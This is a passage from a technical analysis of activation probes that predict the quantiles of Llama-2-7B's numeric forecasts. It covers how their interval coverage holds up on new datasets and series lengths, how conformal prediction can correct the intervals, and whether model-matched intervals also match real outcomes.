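The mixed probe has the easiest test because, with up to 120 windows per series and a random split, almost every test window has training windows from the same series. Its coverage shows that the method works on real data as well as on synthetic curves, despite the much wider range of magnitudes. Piskorz and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound for the other probes.

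The five-fold test split the sub-datasets into five groups and used five probes, each trained on a different four of the groups. Each probe predicted quantiles for the group left out of its training data. This test most closely matches training a probe on a varied collection and then applying it to a dataset of one's own.

However, a new sub-dataset may cover the same subject as one in the training data. The Monash archive stores some data separately by frequency, and the datasets that Gruver and colleagues evaluated include monthly, quarterly and yearly tourism, and hourly and weekly traffic. Sunspots appear in both collections. If the 31 sub-datasets include these and are grouped at random, there is at least an 80% chance that a probe tested on yearly tourism was trained on monthly tourism. Coverage on a new subject could therefore be lower than 82.1%. Keeping related sub-datasets in the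 same group would show how much lower.

The synthetic probe had no real series in its training data. Its poor result is unlikely to be due to too few training examples, because the combined synthetic data contain about 66,000 series, more than the real data. But the synthetic series come from only seven kinds of curve and cover a much narrower range of magnitudes than the real series.

Studies of probes that predict whether a text answer is correct have found a similar loss. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that probes perform well on familiar data but generally fail to transfer to other data, and *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) finds that structured features transfer more reliably than raw activations. The five-fold result looks mild by comparison, but achieving the right average coverage is easier than telling right answers from wrong ones.

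### How many samples the intervals miss

A 90% interval should leave out 10 of every 100 samples. The five-fold probes' intervals cover 82.1% of samples, so they leave out about 18 of every 100, 1.8 times as many as intended. The synthetic probe's intervals leave out about 32, more than three times the intended number.

The misses may also be concentrated at one end. Suppose someone uses the upper end of the five-fold probes' 90% interval as a limit that only 5% of the model's samples should exceed. If 5% of samples fall below the lower end, as intended, then 12.9% lie above the upper end. Counting the misses at each end separately would show whether this happens, but Piskorz and colleagues report only the total.

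The five-fold probes' 50% intervals contain 43.4% of samples, and their 95% intervals contain 89.4%, so the 95% intervals miss more than twice the intended 5%. For the mixed probe, an unsigned summary by Papernotes gives coverage of 48.8% for the 50% interval and 94.3% for the 95% interval. Both are close to nominal, in line with the mixed probe's result at 90%.

All three intervals from the five-fold probes therefore contain too few samples, but this does not show why. The table compares their coverage with the coverage that two simple errors would produce for normally distributed samples.

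| | 50% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold probes | 43.4 | 82.1 | 89.4 |
| Correct centre, 17% too narrow | 42 | 83 | 90 |
| Correct width, off centre by 0.6 standard deviations | 43 | 84 | 91 |

Both errors produce coverage within two points of the published figures at every level. In the first, the probe locates the distribution correctly but underestimates its spread; in the second, it estimates the spread correctly but places the whole distribution too high or too low. Only the first would be a failure to read the model's uncertainty. The predicted quantiles could distinguish the two, because they give the errors in the median and the width for every sequence.

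The synthetic probe's error probably varies between series, since Piskorz and colleagues found that the probe worked well on some sub-datasets and badly on others. If the error were the same for every series, coverage of 67.7% would mean the probe's intervals were about 40% too narrow.

### Differences between sub-datasets

To show these differences, Piskorz and colleagues plotted the distance between the predicted median and the median of the model's samples for each sub-dataset. The synthetic probe predicts the median well for some sub-datasets but makes much larger errors on others. They suspect the main cause is variation in scale. For example, the synthetic probe's list of powers of ten ends at 10⁴, while the samples go up to 10¹³.

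The plot has two limitations as evidence about coverage. First, it shows absolute errors, which tend to grow with the size of the numbers. A 1% error is 0.01 for a median of 1 and ten billion for a median of 10¹², so a large absolute error on a sub-dataset with large numbers may be small in relative terms. Second, the effect of an error in the median depends on the spread of the samples. If the median is off by 5 and the IQR is 3.4, as in the earlier airline-like example series, a 50% interval of the right width would miss most of the samples. If the IQR is 340, the same error would hardly affect coverage.

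Piskorz and colleagues report only average coverage, not coverage for each sub-dataset. The standard errors give some idea of how much coverage varies if, as assumed for the synthetic data, they measure variation between test sequences. The mixed probe was tested on 20% of the sequences, or about 9,000. If the other tests were the same size, the standard deviation of coverage is about 9 points for the mixed probe, 19 for the five-fold probes and 38 for the synthetic probe.

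The test size is uncertain for the last two. If the standard error has this meaning, the synthetic probe's test cannot have included all 45,000 sequences. Coverage that averages 67.7% can have a standard deviation of at most 47 points, which over 45,000 sequences would give a standard error of at most about 0.2, not 0.4. The design of the five-fold test suggests that it did include every sequence, which would raise the estimate for the five-fold probes from 19 points to more than 30.

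A standard deviation of 38 points means that the synthetic probe's average describes few individual series. One pattern that fits is coverage of 93% for 70% of the series and 9% for the other 30%. The intervals would be about right for most series and nearly useless for the rest. This would agree with what Piskorz and colleagues found for the median, and the probe would be usable if users could tell beforehand which series it can handle.

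The average can also hide differences because the sub-datasets vary in size. A Monash dataset with 50 long series supplies up to 6,000 sequences, while a Darts dataset with one series supplies at most 120. The published averages almost certainly weight each sequence equally, rather than each sub-dataset. If they were averages of 31 sub-dataset figures, a standard error of 0.4 would mean the synthetic probe's coverage varied between sub-datasets by only about 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with the probe succeeding on some and failing on others.

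When each sequence has equal weight in the average, one large sub-dataset can account for the whole difference between the mixed and five-fold probes. If coverage were 40% on a sub-dataset with 6,000 sequences and 88.5% on all the others, the average would be 82%. But if coverage fell from 88.5% to zero on all eight Darts series, which are small but make up more than a quarter of the sub-datasets, the average would drop by less than 2 points.

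The standard error of 0.2 is therefore misleadingly small for someone with a new dataset. It describes the precision of the average over these particular sequences, which provide at most 31 independent tests of how coverage carries over to a new dataset. If coverage varied between sub-datasets with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of an average over 31 equally weighted sub-datasets would be 2.7 points, and coverage on a single new dataset would typically differ from the average by much more.

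### What transfer says about the activations

Piskorz and colleagues call the probes' ability to generalise in these experiments "encouraging" and say it shows the "universality" of the model's representations of numbers. If the model represented uncertainty in the same way for births, traffic and sine waves, a probe trained on some of these should work on the others. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the result more cautiously as "partial transferability to unseen data distributions".

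The figures fit the cautious wording better. The mixed probe cannot show that a representation is universal, because it was trained on every sub-dataset and could have learned a separate rule for each. The synthetic probe is the hardest test, and its 90% intervals miss almost a third of the samples. That result does not refute universality either, since the probe could fail on numbers outside the range of magnitudes it was trained on, even if the activations represented their spread in the same way as for the synthetic data. A fairer test would use only real series whose samples fall within the range of the synthetic data.

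Average coverage can be misleading for the five-fold result too, even though that result looks like the best evidence for a shared representation. If the groups are random, the training and held-out sub-datasets will have similar mixes of large and small numbers. A single interval computed from the pooled training samples, without any activations, should therefore also contain roughly 90% of the held-out samples on average.

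Coverage of 82.1% therefore does not prove that the five-fold probes read uncertainty from the activations of unfamiliar series. The correlation between predicted and sampled IQRs within each held-out sub-dataset would be much better evidence, because the numbers there are often of similar size. Piskorz and colleagues report this correlation for synthetic series but not for real ones.

### Shorter and longer series

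The length experiment used synthetic series at scale 1, where the median samples lie between −1 and 1. Piskorz and colleagues trained one probe on all twelve series lengths in the data, from 3 to 40 values, and another on only the five lengths from 10 to 20 (10, 13, 15, 17 and 20). They then tested both probes on the shorter lengths (3, 5 and 7) and the longer ones (25, 30, 35 and 40). The first probe serves as a control because its training data included these lengths.

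Piskorz and colleagues plot coverage against series length and describe both probes as reasonably calibrated. The restricted probe's coverage deviated slightly more from the nominal level, particularly at the lengths furthest from its training range. Papernotes describes this effect as a slight drop in coverage.

The restricted probe was trained on only five of the twelve lengths, which is about 6,000 series instead of 14,400 if the lengths are equally common. Some of its extra error could come from the smaller training set rather than the unfamiliar lengths. Training the full-range probe on a random 6,000 series would make the training sets equal in size.

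Overlap between windows, on the other hand, makes windows of unfamiliar lengths easier for the probe. Before filtering, about three in ten test windows end at the same point of the same curve as at least one of the restricted probe's training windows, so the probe may do well on those test windows because it has learned the curve.

Piskorz and colleagues summarise the result as "some, albeit limited, generalisation across context lengths". For this experiment, that summary is if anything more negative than their description of the plot, where they report only slightly larger deviations. The narrow range of series lengths tested is a more serious limitation than the loss of coverage. The longest test series has twice as many values as the restricted probe's longest training series, and no probe was tested on more than 40 values.

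Forecasters often have series longer than the 40 values tested. Ten years of monthly sales make 120 values, and Gruver and colleagues gave GPT-3 up to the 500 most recent values of each Monash series. Longer series would also fit in Llama-2-7B's input, since 40 values at four decimal places take up about 300 tokens and the model accepts up to 4,096. A user could cut a long series down to its last 40 values, but for daily data this leaves less than six weeks, too little to show a yearly pattern. Applying the probe to a full series of 500 values would mean using it on a series more than ten times as long as any tested.

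Someone applying a probe to new data would probably have a new domain as well as a new series length. Piskorz and colleagues tested these changes separately. Their real-data probes had the same range of lengths in training and testing, and their length experiment used familiar kinds of curve. The results therefore don't show how well a probe would handle both changes at once. A probe might work on longer sine waves because it has learned how the model's uncertainty changes along a sine wave, which would help little with hospital admissions. The existing real data would allow a combined test without new sampling, by training on sequences of 10 to 20 values from four groups of sub-datasets and testing on the other lengths in the fifth.

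Coverage is also a poor check for intervals that are too wide, an error that seems likely at new lengths. After three values of a noiseless sine wave, the model has little information about the pattern, and its samples should vary widely. After 40 values it may have several full cycles to continue, and its samples should be closer together. A probe trained on 10 to 20 values might not narrow its intervals enough for the longest series. But excess width adds little to the coverage of a 95% interval, so even a large error of this kind would look small on a plot of coverage. Plotting the average predicted IQR and the average sample IQR against length would make it visible.

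## Why coverage falls under shift, and how it can be restored

A quantile probe can lose coverage on new series for three reasons. The activations may hold no information about how widely the model's samples will spread. They may hold that information in a different form from the one the probe learned to read. Or the probe may be unable to output the correct quantiles, whatever its input. Retraining on the new domain can fix a change in form, but it cannot recover missing information. A limit on the probe's output requires a different probe design.

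Piskorz and colleagues favour differences in scale as the explanation, which points to the probe's output as the cause. This is also the easiest of the three causes to check.

### No class for large numbers

The synthetic probe's classes end at 10⁴, and the correct scaled values in training stayed below 10, so the probe learned to produce numbers only up to about 10⁵. The model's samples for the real series go up to 10¹³. A quantile of 5 × 10¹² belongs to class 12, which the probe doesn't have, so the regressor would have to return a scaled value of 5 × 10⁸ to reach it from class 4. This is possible in principle because the network's output has no upper limit, but the regressor was never trained to return values nearly that large.

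This limit follows from the published settings, but Piskorz and colleagues do not measure its effect. As a rough calculation, suppose the synthetic probe covers none of the samples for series beyond its range and 88.5% of the samples for the rest, which is the mixed probe's coverage. The missing classes would then explain the whole drop to 67.7% if about 24% of the test sequences were out of range. The existing samples are enough to count those sequences.

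The five-fold probes trained on real data, so their lists of classes should be longer. If each list comes from the probe's own training data, the limit affects only sub-datasets with larger or smaller numbers than any in the other four groups. But about 3,300 sequences from such sub-datasets, with no coverage, would lower the average from 88.5% to 82.1%, and one large sub-dataset could contain that many.

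Adding classes to a trained probe would not help, because it has no examples to learn when to choose them. The regressor also takes the candidate power of ten as an input, and 10¹³ is a billion times larger than any value it received in training. A better design might express the power of ten relative to the series. Class 0 would mean the next value has the same power of ten as the largest value so far, and class −1 would mean it is one power lower. The same few classes would then work for births, web traffic and national accounts.

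Users could also divide a series by a power of ten before giving it to the language model, much as Gruver and colleagues rescaled their inputs. The probe would then predict how the model continues the rescaled series, which may differ from how it continues the original.

### A changed relation between activations and uncertainty

Missing classes cannot explain poor coverage on series whose numbers are within the probe's range. For those series, either the activations lack information about the spread or the relation between the two has changed. The most detailed evidence on this question comes from probes for text answers. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answer is, and tested them at five degrees of distance from their training data (*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*).

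They scored the probes with the prediction-rejection ratio. To compute it, one discards the answers in order of predicted uncertainty, most uncertain first, and records the average correctness of those that remain. This gives a curve, and the ratio compares the area under it with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

PRR = (area for probe − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

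If the three areas are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.85, the ratio is (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. A perfect ranking scores 1, guessing scores 0, and a ranking worse than guessing scores below 0.

The table gives the ratios for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets of questions with short answers. Every probe had 1,800 training examples.

| Training data | Probe on the middle layer | Probe on the last layer |
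|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Nine other datasets, from the same and other tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The middle-layer probe loses about a quarter of its score when only the test dataset is new, and about half when the training data come from a single dataset for another task. The model's probability for its own answer, which needs no training data, scores 0.57 throughout. It beats both probes except on familiar data, where the middle-layer probe is slightly better.

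To test whether the information had disappeared, Stacey and colleagues reduced the activations at layer 16 to the two directions that best predicted correctness in the training data. On PubmedQA, a medical dataset with longer answers, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.35 with correctness when the directions came from PubmedQA's own training examples, and −0.07 or −0.09 when the directions came from other datasets. The test activations were the same each time, so the information was still there, but directions from other datasets did not recover it. They conclude that the relation between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another.

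Something similar could happen with numbers. A probe trained on noisy synthetic curves might learn to predict widely scattered samples whenever recent values jump a lot. Daily births also jump, because fewer babies are born at weekends, but a model that recognises the weekly pattern may give nearly the same answer every time. The probe's interval would then be too wide. The opposite error, an interval that is too narrow, would reduce coverage. It could occur when a series looks smooth but the model is still uncertain, for example because the series has reached a level where the model predicts a turn.

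The comparison with text has two weaknesses. First, the probes in that study predict whether an answer is correct, which depends on the facts as well as the model. The spread of samples depends only on the model, and Kossen and colleagues' probes for the spread of text answers transferred better than probes for correctness, so quantile probes may lose less performance under shift. Second, the prediction-rejection ratio measures only ranking. A probe that predicted half the true IQR for every series would rank them perfectly and still have poor coverage.

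The retraining test would work for numbers too. One would train a probe on part of a real sub-dataset, then compare its predicted IQRs on the rest with those of the five-fold probe trained without that sub-dataset. If the retrained probe did much better, the information was present and the relation had changed. If both did badly, the activations might lack the information, or the probe's design might be at fault. The mixed probe's near-nominal average coverage is only weak evidence that the information is present.

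### Which layers and tokens transfer

Transfer also depends on which layers the activations come from, and the quantile probe's layers look unfavourable. It uses the last eight of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. Stacey and colleagues compared single layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32. After training on a different task, their probe scored 0.30 with layer 16, 0.09 with layer 24, 0.06 with layer 28 and −0.10 with the last layer. The gaps were much smaller on familiar data, with scores of 0.59 for layer 16 and 0.51 for layer 28.

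The pattern held for most of the six models they tested. After training on a different task, the middle layer scored 0.20 on average and the last layer scored 0.05. The exception was Qwen-2.5-3B, which scored highest eight layers after the middle.

Piskorz and colleagues compared layers only on series like those in training, so their comparison could not show whether some layers transfer better than others. They found that spread was about equally readable from layer 16 onwards, while the median was easiest to predict around layer 30. A probe might therefore do best using middle layers for an interval's width and later layers for its position. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

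The results on which tokens to use are harder to apply to quantile probes, which run before the answer exists. Averaging the activations over all the tokens of an answer transferred better than using the last one, with scores of 0.20 and 0.08 respectively after training on a different task. The closest equivalent to a quantile probe is a probe on the last token before the answer. Averaged over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.46 on familiar data and 0.07 after training on a different task, compared with 0.58 and 0.25 for the average over answer tokens.

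Averaging over the input tokens instead did even worse, at 0.23 and 0.04, so it is not an obvious improvement for a number series. A user could generate one number and average over its digits, but doing so would lose most of the time savings from the probe.

### More varied training data

Variety in the training data seems to matter more than quantity. In the table above, training on 200 examples from each of nine datasets gave a score of 0.46, while training on 1,800 examples from one dataset for the same task gave 0.26. For Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 0.35 and 0.11. The advantage was smaller when all the training data came from a different task. In that case, using several datasets instead of one raised the score from 0.32 to 0.35 for Llama and from 0.21 to 0.30 for Gemma.

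Enlarging the training set without making it more varied had a weaker and less consistent effect. With four times as many examples, the middle-layer probe's score rose from 0.36 to 0.40 when only the test dataset was new, and from 0.30 to 0.32 when the task was new. With twice as many, the new-task score fell to 0.17. Some of this variation is chance, since repeated training runs in that setting differ by about 0.05.

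Training data should also cover a wider range of series lengths, as Piskorz and colleagues recommend. Probes trained on short inputs tend to lose accuracy on long ones, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that broad generalisation required both a suitable probe design and diverse training data.

Piskorz and colleagues could make their real data more varied with the same amount of sampling by taking ten windows from each of twelve times as many series, instead of up to 120 windows from each. They could also add small sets of series from new domains. Drawing 100 samples for a series of 20 values takes 3.28 seconds on one H100 processor, so a thousand new series would take about 55 minutes. They name a universal probe, which would work for a given language model on any task or domain, as a key next step. Even with varied training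 data, such a probe would still be applied to series unlike any it was trained on.

### Sampling when a series looks unfamiliar

For those series, a program can ignore the probe and sample from the model. Stacey and colleagues tested a version of this idea for text. Their Hybrid Back-Off method combines a probe's score with the probability the model gave to its answer, and gives the probability more weight as the activations get further from the training data.

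They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

where x is the new activation, μ is the mean of the training activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. A given deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training activations vary little. The method then ranks the new distance among those of the training examples. An example closer than all of them gets roughly equal weights for the probe and the probability, and one further away than half of them gets no weight for the probe at all.

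For Llama's short answers, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 when only the test dataset was new, better than either the probe or the probability alone. In the three harder settings it scored 0.57, the same as the probability alone. It failed with long answers because the probability did no better than guessing.

The fallback is more dependable for numbers because the model's samples come from the distribution that the probe tries to predict. Sampling therefore works on any series, and its only drawback is the time it takes. A simple rule would be to sample whenever a series' distance is greater than that of 95% of held-out familiar series. The probe would save no time if every new series exceeded this threshold, but if 10% did, the average time per series would be 0.034 + 0.1 × 3.28 = 0.36 seconds, a ninth of the time needed to sample every series.

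The smallest synthetic dataset has about 14,000 training series, which is too few to compute the distance directly for the full input of 32,768 numbers, because inverting Σ requires more series than dimensions. Using one layer, with 4,096 numbers, avoids the problem. The program should also sample whenever the series contains values beyond the probe's largest class. It can check this without activations.

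A large distance shows that the activations are unusual, but the interval may still be right. It is more dangerous when activations look familiar but their relation to the spread has changed, which only samples can reveal. To check a new domain, a user can draw one sample for each of 100 series and count how many fall inside the predicted 90% intervals. If the true coverage were 90%, the probability of a count of 82 or lower would be about 1%. The user can also correct the intervals with the same samples.

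### Correcting the intervals

Conformal prediction methods set the width of a predictor's intervals using its errors on examples it was not trained on. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) adapts this approach to predicted quantiles. The method does not change the trained predictor, so it can be added to an existing probe.

For each calibration series, one takes the probe's interval from L to U and a sample y from the model, and computes

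E = max( L − y, y − U )

The score is the sample's distance from the nearer end of the interval, counted as positive if the sample lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. If the 90% interval for the example series runs from 116.0 to 133.0, a sample of 141.0 scores 8.0 and a sample of 123.4 scores −7.4.

The correction Q is the kth smallest of the n calibration scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and 1 − α is the nominal level. For 99 scores at the 90% level, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. The corrected interval runs from L − Q to U + Q. If the 90th smallest score is 4.0, the interval for the example series widens to 112.0 to 137.0. If it is −1.5, the original intervals were too wide, and the example interval narrows to 117.5 to 131.5.

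The guarantee follows from how the score of a sample from a new series ranks among the 99 calibration scores. If all 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The sample lies inside the corrected interval when its score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens for ranks 1 to 90. Without ties, the probability is therefore exactly 90%. In general, Romano and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 91% here.

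This holds however bad the probe is, but a bad probe needs a large correction. With uncorrected coverage of 82.1%, about 81 of the 99 scores would be zero or negative and 18 would be positive. The correction would then be about the ninth smallest positive score, which would widen the intervals enough to include half of the missed samples.

The coverage probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new series. With any one set of 99 scores, coverage will typically be off by about 3 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 1 point for a set of 999.

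Calibration data for a quantile probe are unusually easy to get because the targets are the model's own samples, so there is no need to wait for real outcomes. At 1.59 seconds per sample, drawing one sample for each of 99 series from the new domain takes less than three minutes. The calibration series must be new to the probe, because windows from curves it has memorised would give scores that are too low, and the correction would then be too small for other series.

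The basic score does not suit data that mix scales. A correction of 500 makes the interval too wide to be useful for a series near 1 and has almost no effect on a series near 10¹². This can be fixed by dividing each score by the range of its input series and multiplying the correction by the range of the new series. The guarantee still holds because it applies to any score computed the same way for every series. In the example, the input values run from 112.0 to 121.1, a range of 9.1, so a scaled correction of 0.3 would extend the interval by about 2.7 at each end.

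Romano and colleagues also describe a version that corrects the two ends of the interval separately. With 99 scores for each end, the correction at each end is the 95th smallest of its scores, so on average at most 5% of samples fall below the interval and at most 5% above it. This version suits users who need only an upper limit, since the ordinary correction can leave all the misses at one end.

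### Many samples from one series

Samples from the same series share the probe's errors, so using all 100 samples for each of the 99 series would give 9,900 scores that are not independent. If the probe places an interval far too low, nearly all the samples for that series lie above it, and together they reveal only one error. The rank argument also fails, because a sample from a new series is not interchangeable with samples that come in groups.

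The simplest solution is to use one sample per series. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) studied this problem in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, using the example of hospital patients with several observations each. They compared pooling the groups' distributions with picking one observation from each group, once or repeatedly. For users who want a coverage guarantee, they recommended repeated picking, which makes the result depend less on which observations were chosen.

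Repeated samples also allow a stronger guarantee. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, construct intervals with second-moment coverage, which controls the average squared miss rate across inputs. If the intervals miss 10% of samples for every series, the average square is 0.01. If they miss none for half of the series and 20% for the other half, the average miss rate is still 10%, but the average square is 0.02. Controlling the square therefore penalises uneven coverage. In their experiments, this widened the intervals when the underlying predictor was poorly calibrated but hardly changed them when it was accurate. Their method needs independent repeated measurements, which the model's samples for one series provide.

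The data have further levels of grouping, since samples belong to windows, windows to series, and series to sub-datasets. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) distinguishes work on predicting for a new group from work on predicting another observation in a known group. Someone who calibrates on admissions from 99 hospitals and then forecasts for a hundredth is predicting for a new group, and should use one window per hospital. Someone who will only forecast for the same 99 hospitals can use those hospitals' past windows.

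The same reasoning explains why a correction holds only for the domain the calibration series came from. Scores from tourism data are not exchangeable with a score from electricity data. A guarantee for new domains in general would require treating each domain as a group and using one score from each. With 31 sub-datasets that the probe had not trained on, the correction would be the 29th smallest score, and coverage would be about 91%, provided that the new domain resembled a random draw from the same collection. Only the few worst domains would determine the width, so the intervals could be very wide for most series.

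### Uneven coverage after correction

Even within the calibrated domain, the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average across series and not for each one. Suppose a probe covers 93% of samples for 70% of the series and 9% for the rest, which is one pattern that would fit the synthetic probe's results. A single correction has to widen every interval until average coverage reaches 90%. By then the good intervals are much too wide and contain all their samples, so the poor ones contain only about 67% of theirs (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 67 ≈ 90).

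Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, call correct marginal coverage "a fairly weak requirement". One remedy they propose is to sort the data into bins and calibrate each bin separately, which they show gives a stronger guarantee based on auto-calibration instead of marginal coverage.

For the quantile probe, the bins could group series by predicted IQR relative to the range of the input. Narrow and wide intervals would then get different corrections, which would counter an imperfect probe's tendency to predict spreads too close to the average. Ten bins with 99 series each would need 990 samples, or about 26 minutes of sampling. Binning helps only if the bins separate accurate intervals from inaccurate ones. If the probe predicts the same relative IQR for two series but is accurate for only one, both fall in the same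 bin and get the same correction.

### Reweighting old calibration data

A new calibration set becomes outdated if the mix of series keeps changing. Weighting the examples in an existing set can adapt it to a new mix without new samples. This method applies to covariate shift, which the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same.

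This assumption is doubtful in many applications. For samples from a language model, it holds by construction if the input is the full text of the series, which determines the model's distribution. It may fail if the input is only the activation at the final comma. Two series could produce the same activation there and still lead to different samples, because the model also uses activations from earlier in the series when it generates later tokens.

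*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each calibration score a weight equal to how common its input is in the new data divided by how common it is in the calibration data. Suppose half of the calibration series are short and half are long, while 90% of the new series are long. Each long series then gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and each short one a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. For 90% coverage, the correction is the score at which the accumulated weight, adding from the lowest score up, reaches 90% of the total, which includes the weight of the new series.

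They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise with five input variables, over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the true ratios restored coverage to 90.8%. When the ratios are unknown, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can be used to estimate the weights. If it gives an input probability p of being new, the weight is p / (1 − p). Coverage with these estimated weights was 91.0%.

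Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few scores can dominate. A common estimate of the effective number of scores is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If 90 of 99 calibration series have a weight of 1 and the other nine have a weight of 10, the effective number of series is 180² / 990, or about 33. The new series also has a weight, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. If all 99 calibration series have a weight of 1 and the new series has a weight above 11, the new series accounts for more than 10% of the total weight, and the 90% interval becomes infinitely wide.

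An infinite interval is uninformative but still valid for a series with almost no counterparts in the calibration data. If the series has no counterparts, the ratio used to compute the weights is undefined and the coverage guarantee no longer holds. Weighting therefore cannot adapt a calibration set of synthetic curves with values below 10⁴ to series with values near 10¹³.

Estimating the weights is also difficult with many input variables. With 32,768 activations and only a few hundred series, a classifier could separate old from new almost perfectly, and nearly all the weights would be close to zero or extremely large. Tibshirani and colleagues note that one can weight by a simpler variable if it accounts for the whole shift. For number series, this could be the length or the sampling frequency, as long as short series in the new data resemble short series in the old. *Conformal Inference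 under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) proposes a method that avoids estimating the likelihood ratio and reports better results than earlier methods on data with many variables. The method has not been tried on activations. For a domain that stays the same, drawing 99 new samples is simpler.

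## Whether intervals that match the model also match reality

All the coverage figures so far are measured against the model's own samples. Forecasters usually care about the value that actually occurs, and the model's distribution can be too narrow or too wide for real outcomes. Suppose Llama-2-7B's samples for the example series follow a bell curve centred on 123 with a standard deviation of 2.5, so that their 90% interval runs from 118.9 to 127.1. If the true next values of such series have the same centre but a standard deviation of 4.9, only 60% of them fall inside that interval. Even a probe that reproduces the model's quantiles exactly would then have 90% coverage against the model's samples but only 60% against real outcomes.

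A probe that matches the model less closely can capture fewer or more of the true values. If its intervals were 17% narrower than the model's, one possible explanation for the five-fold result on real data, they would contain 51% of the true values. If they were twice as wide as the model's, they would contain 91% of the true values and 99.9% of the model's samples, so the probe would be nearly calibrated to real outcomes despite describing the model badly. Unless errors cancel in this way, good coverage of real outcomes requires the probe to match the model and the model to match reality.

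### Errors against the true next value

Piskorz and colleagues compared their single-number probes' predictions with the curve's actual next value on the synthetic series at scale 1. The table lists the mean squared error for each probe and for the statistic of the model's output that the probe was trained to predict.

| Statistic | Probe | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0562 | 0.0555 |
| Median | 0.0561 | 0.0553 |
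| Greedy answer | 0.0652 | 0.0668 |

A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that fits a smooth curve to each series, had an error of 0.0717. Guessing the average of the series gave 0.0878, and repeating its last value gave 0.1226. The probe for the mean forecasts almost as well as the model it imitates, and its squared error is 22% lower than the Gaussian process's.

They also measured how many samples the model needs to forecast as well as the probe. The average of the samples had a larger error than the probe until the number of samples reached about 20 to 25. More samples help because averaging removes chance variation. With N samples, the expected squared error is

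error(N) = E + V / N

where E is the error of the exact mean of the model's distribution and V is the average variance of its samples. The error is 0.0555 with 100 samples and about 0.0562 with 20 to 25, which puts V between 0.018 and 0.023.

As an estimate of the model's own mean, the probe is equivalent to far fewer samples. Its squared distance from that mean was 0.0061, about the same as for an average of three or four samples (V divided by 3 or 4). The two counts differ because the probe's departures from the model tend to be towards the true value. If they were unrelated to the model's errors, the probe's error against the truth would be 0.0555 + 0.0061 = 0.0616, assuming that both comparisons use the same test series. Training on thousands of series may smooth out the model's mistakes on individual ones, and the curves that training and test data share may also help.

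These are all errors of point forecasts. Piskorz and colleagues do not report how many true values fall inside the predicted intervals, although they have the true value for every synthetic series. Their results suggest that the model is overconfident. If the true value behaved like one more sample from the model, its average squared distance from the model's mean would equal V, about 0.02. The measured average is 0.055, so true values typically lie 1.5 to 1.8 times as far from the mean as the samples do. If samples and true values both followed bell curves around the model's mean, with that ratio on every series, the model's 90% interval would contain between 64% and 71% of true values.

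This estimate depends on a small difference between two rounded errors and on a sample count read from a plot. A model that is calibrated on most series and badly wrong on a few could produce the same averages. Part of the gap probably comes from the top-p setting, which trims the tails of the samples. Counting how many true values fall inside the existing intervals would show whether the intervals match reality for these series.

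### How often intervals contain real outcomes

Researchers have measured coverage of real outcomes for other models and tasks. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 language models on forecasting quantities with 90% prediction intervals, and none reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. Even the best model's intervals missed about 21% of outcomes, about twice the intended 10%. Calibration was much worse for extremely large or small quantities.

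A quantile probe predicts the distribution of a model's sampled answers, which can differ from the interval the model states. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, compared stated intervals with ones based on token probabilities for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with the answer given as a power of ten. They built the token-probability intervals by adding whole-number answers, most probable first, until their total probability passed the nominal level. The table gives the share of correct answers that each kind of interval covered.

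| Nominal level | Stated interval | Interval from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The token probabilities gave much better coverage, though still below the nominal level. At the 90% level, their intervals were so much wider that they did worse on a score that adds an interval's width to a penalty for misses (33.3 against 27.9, where lower is better). They did better on this score at 95% and 99%. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. But if the same difference appeared for number series, a probe that imitates the samples would be a better guide to the truth than the model's stated interval.

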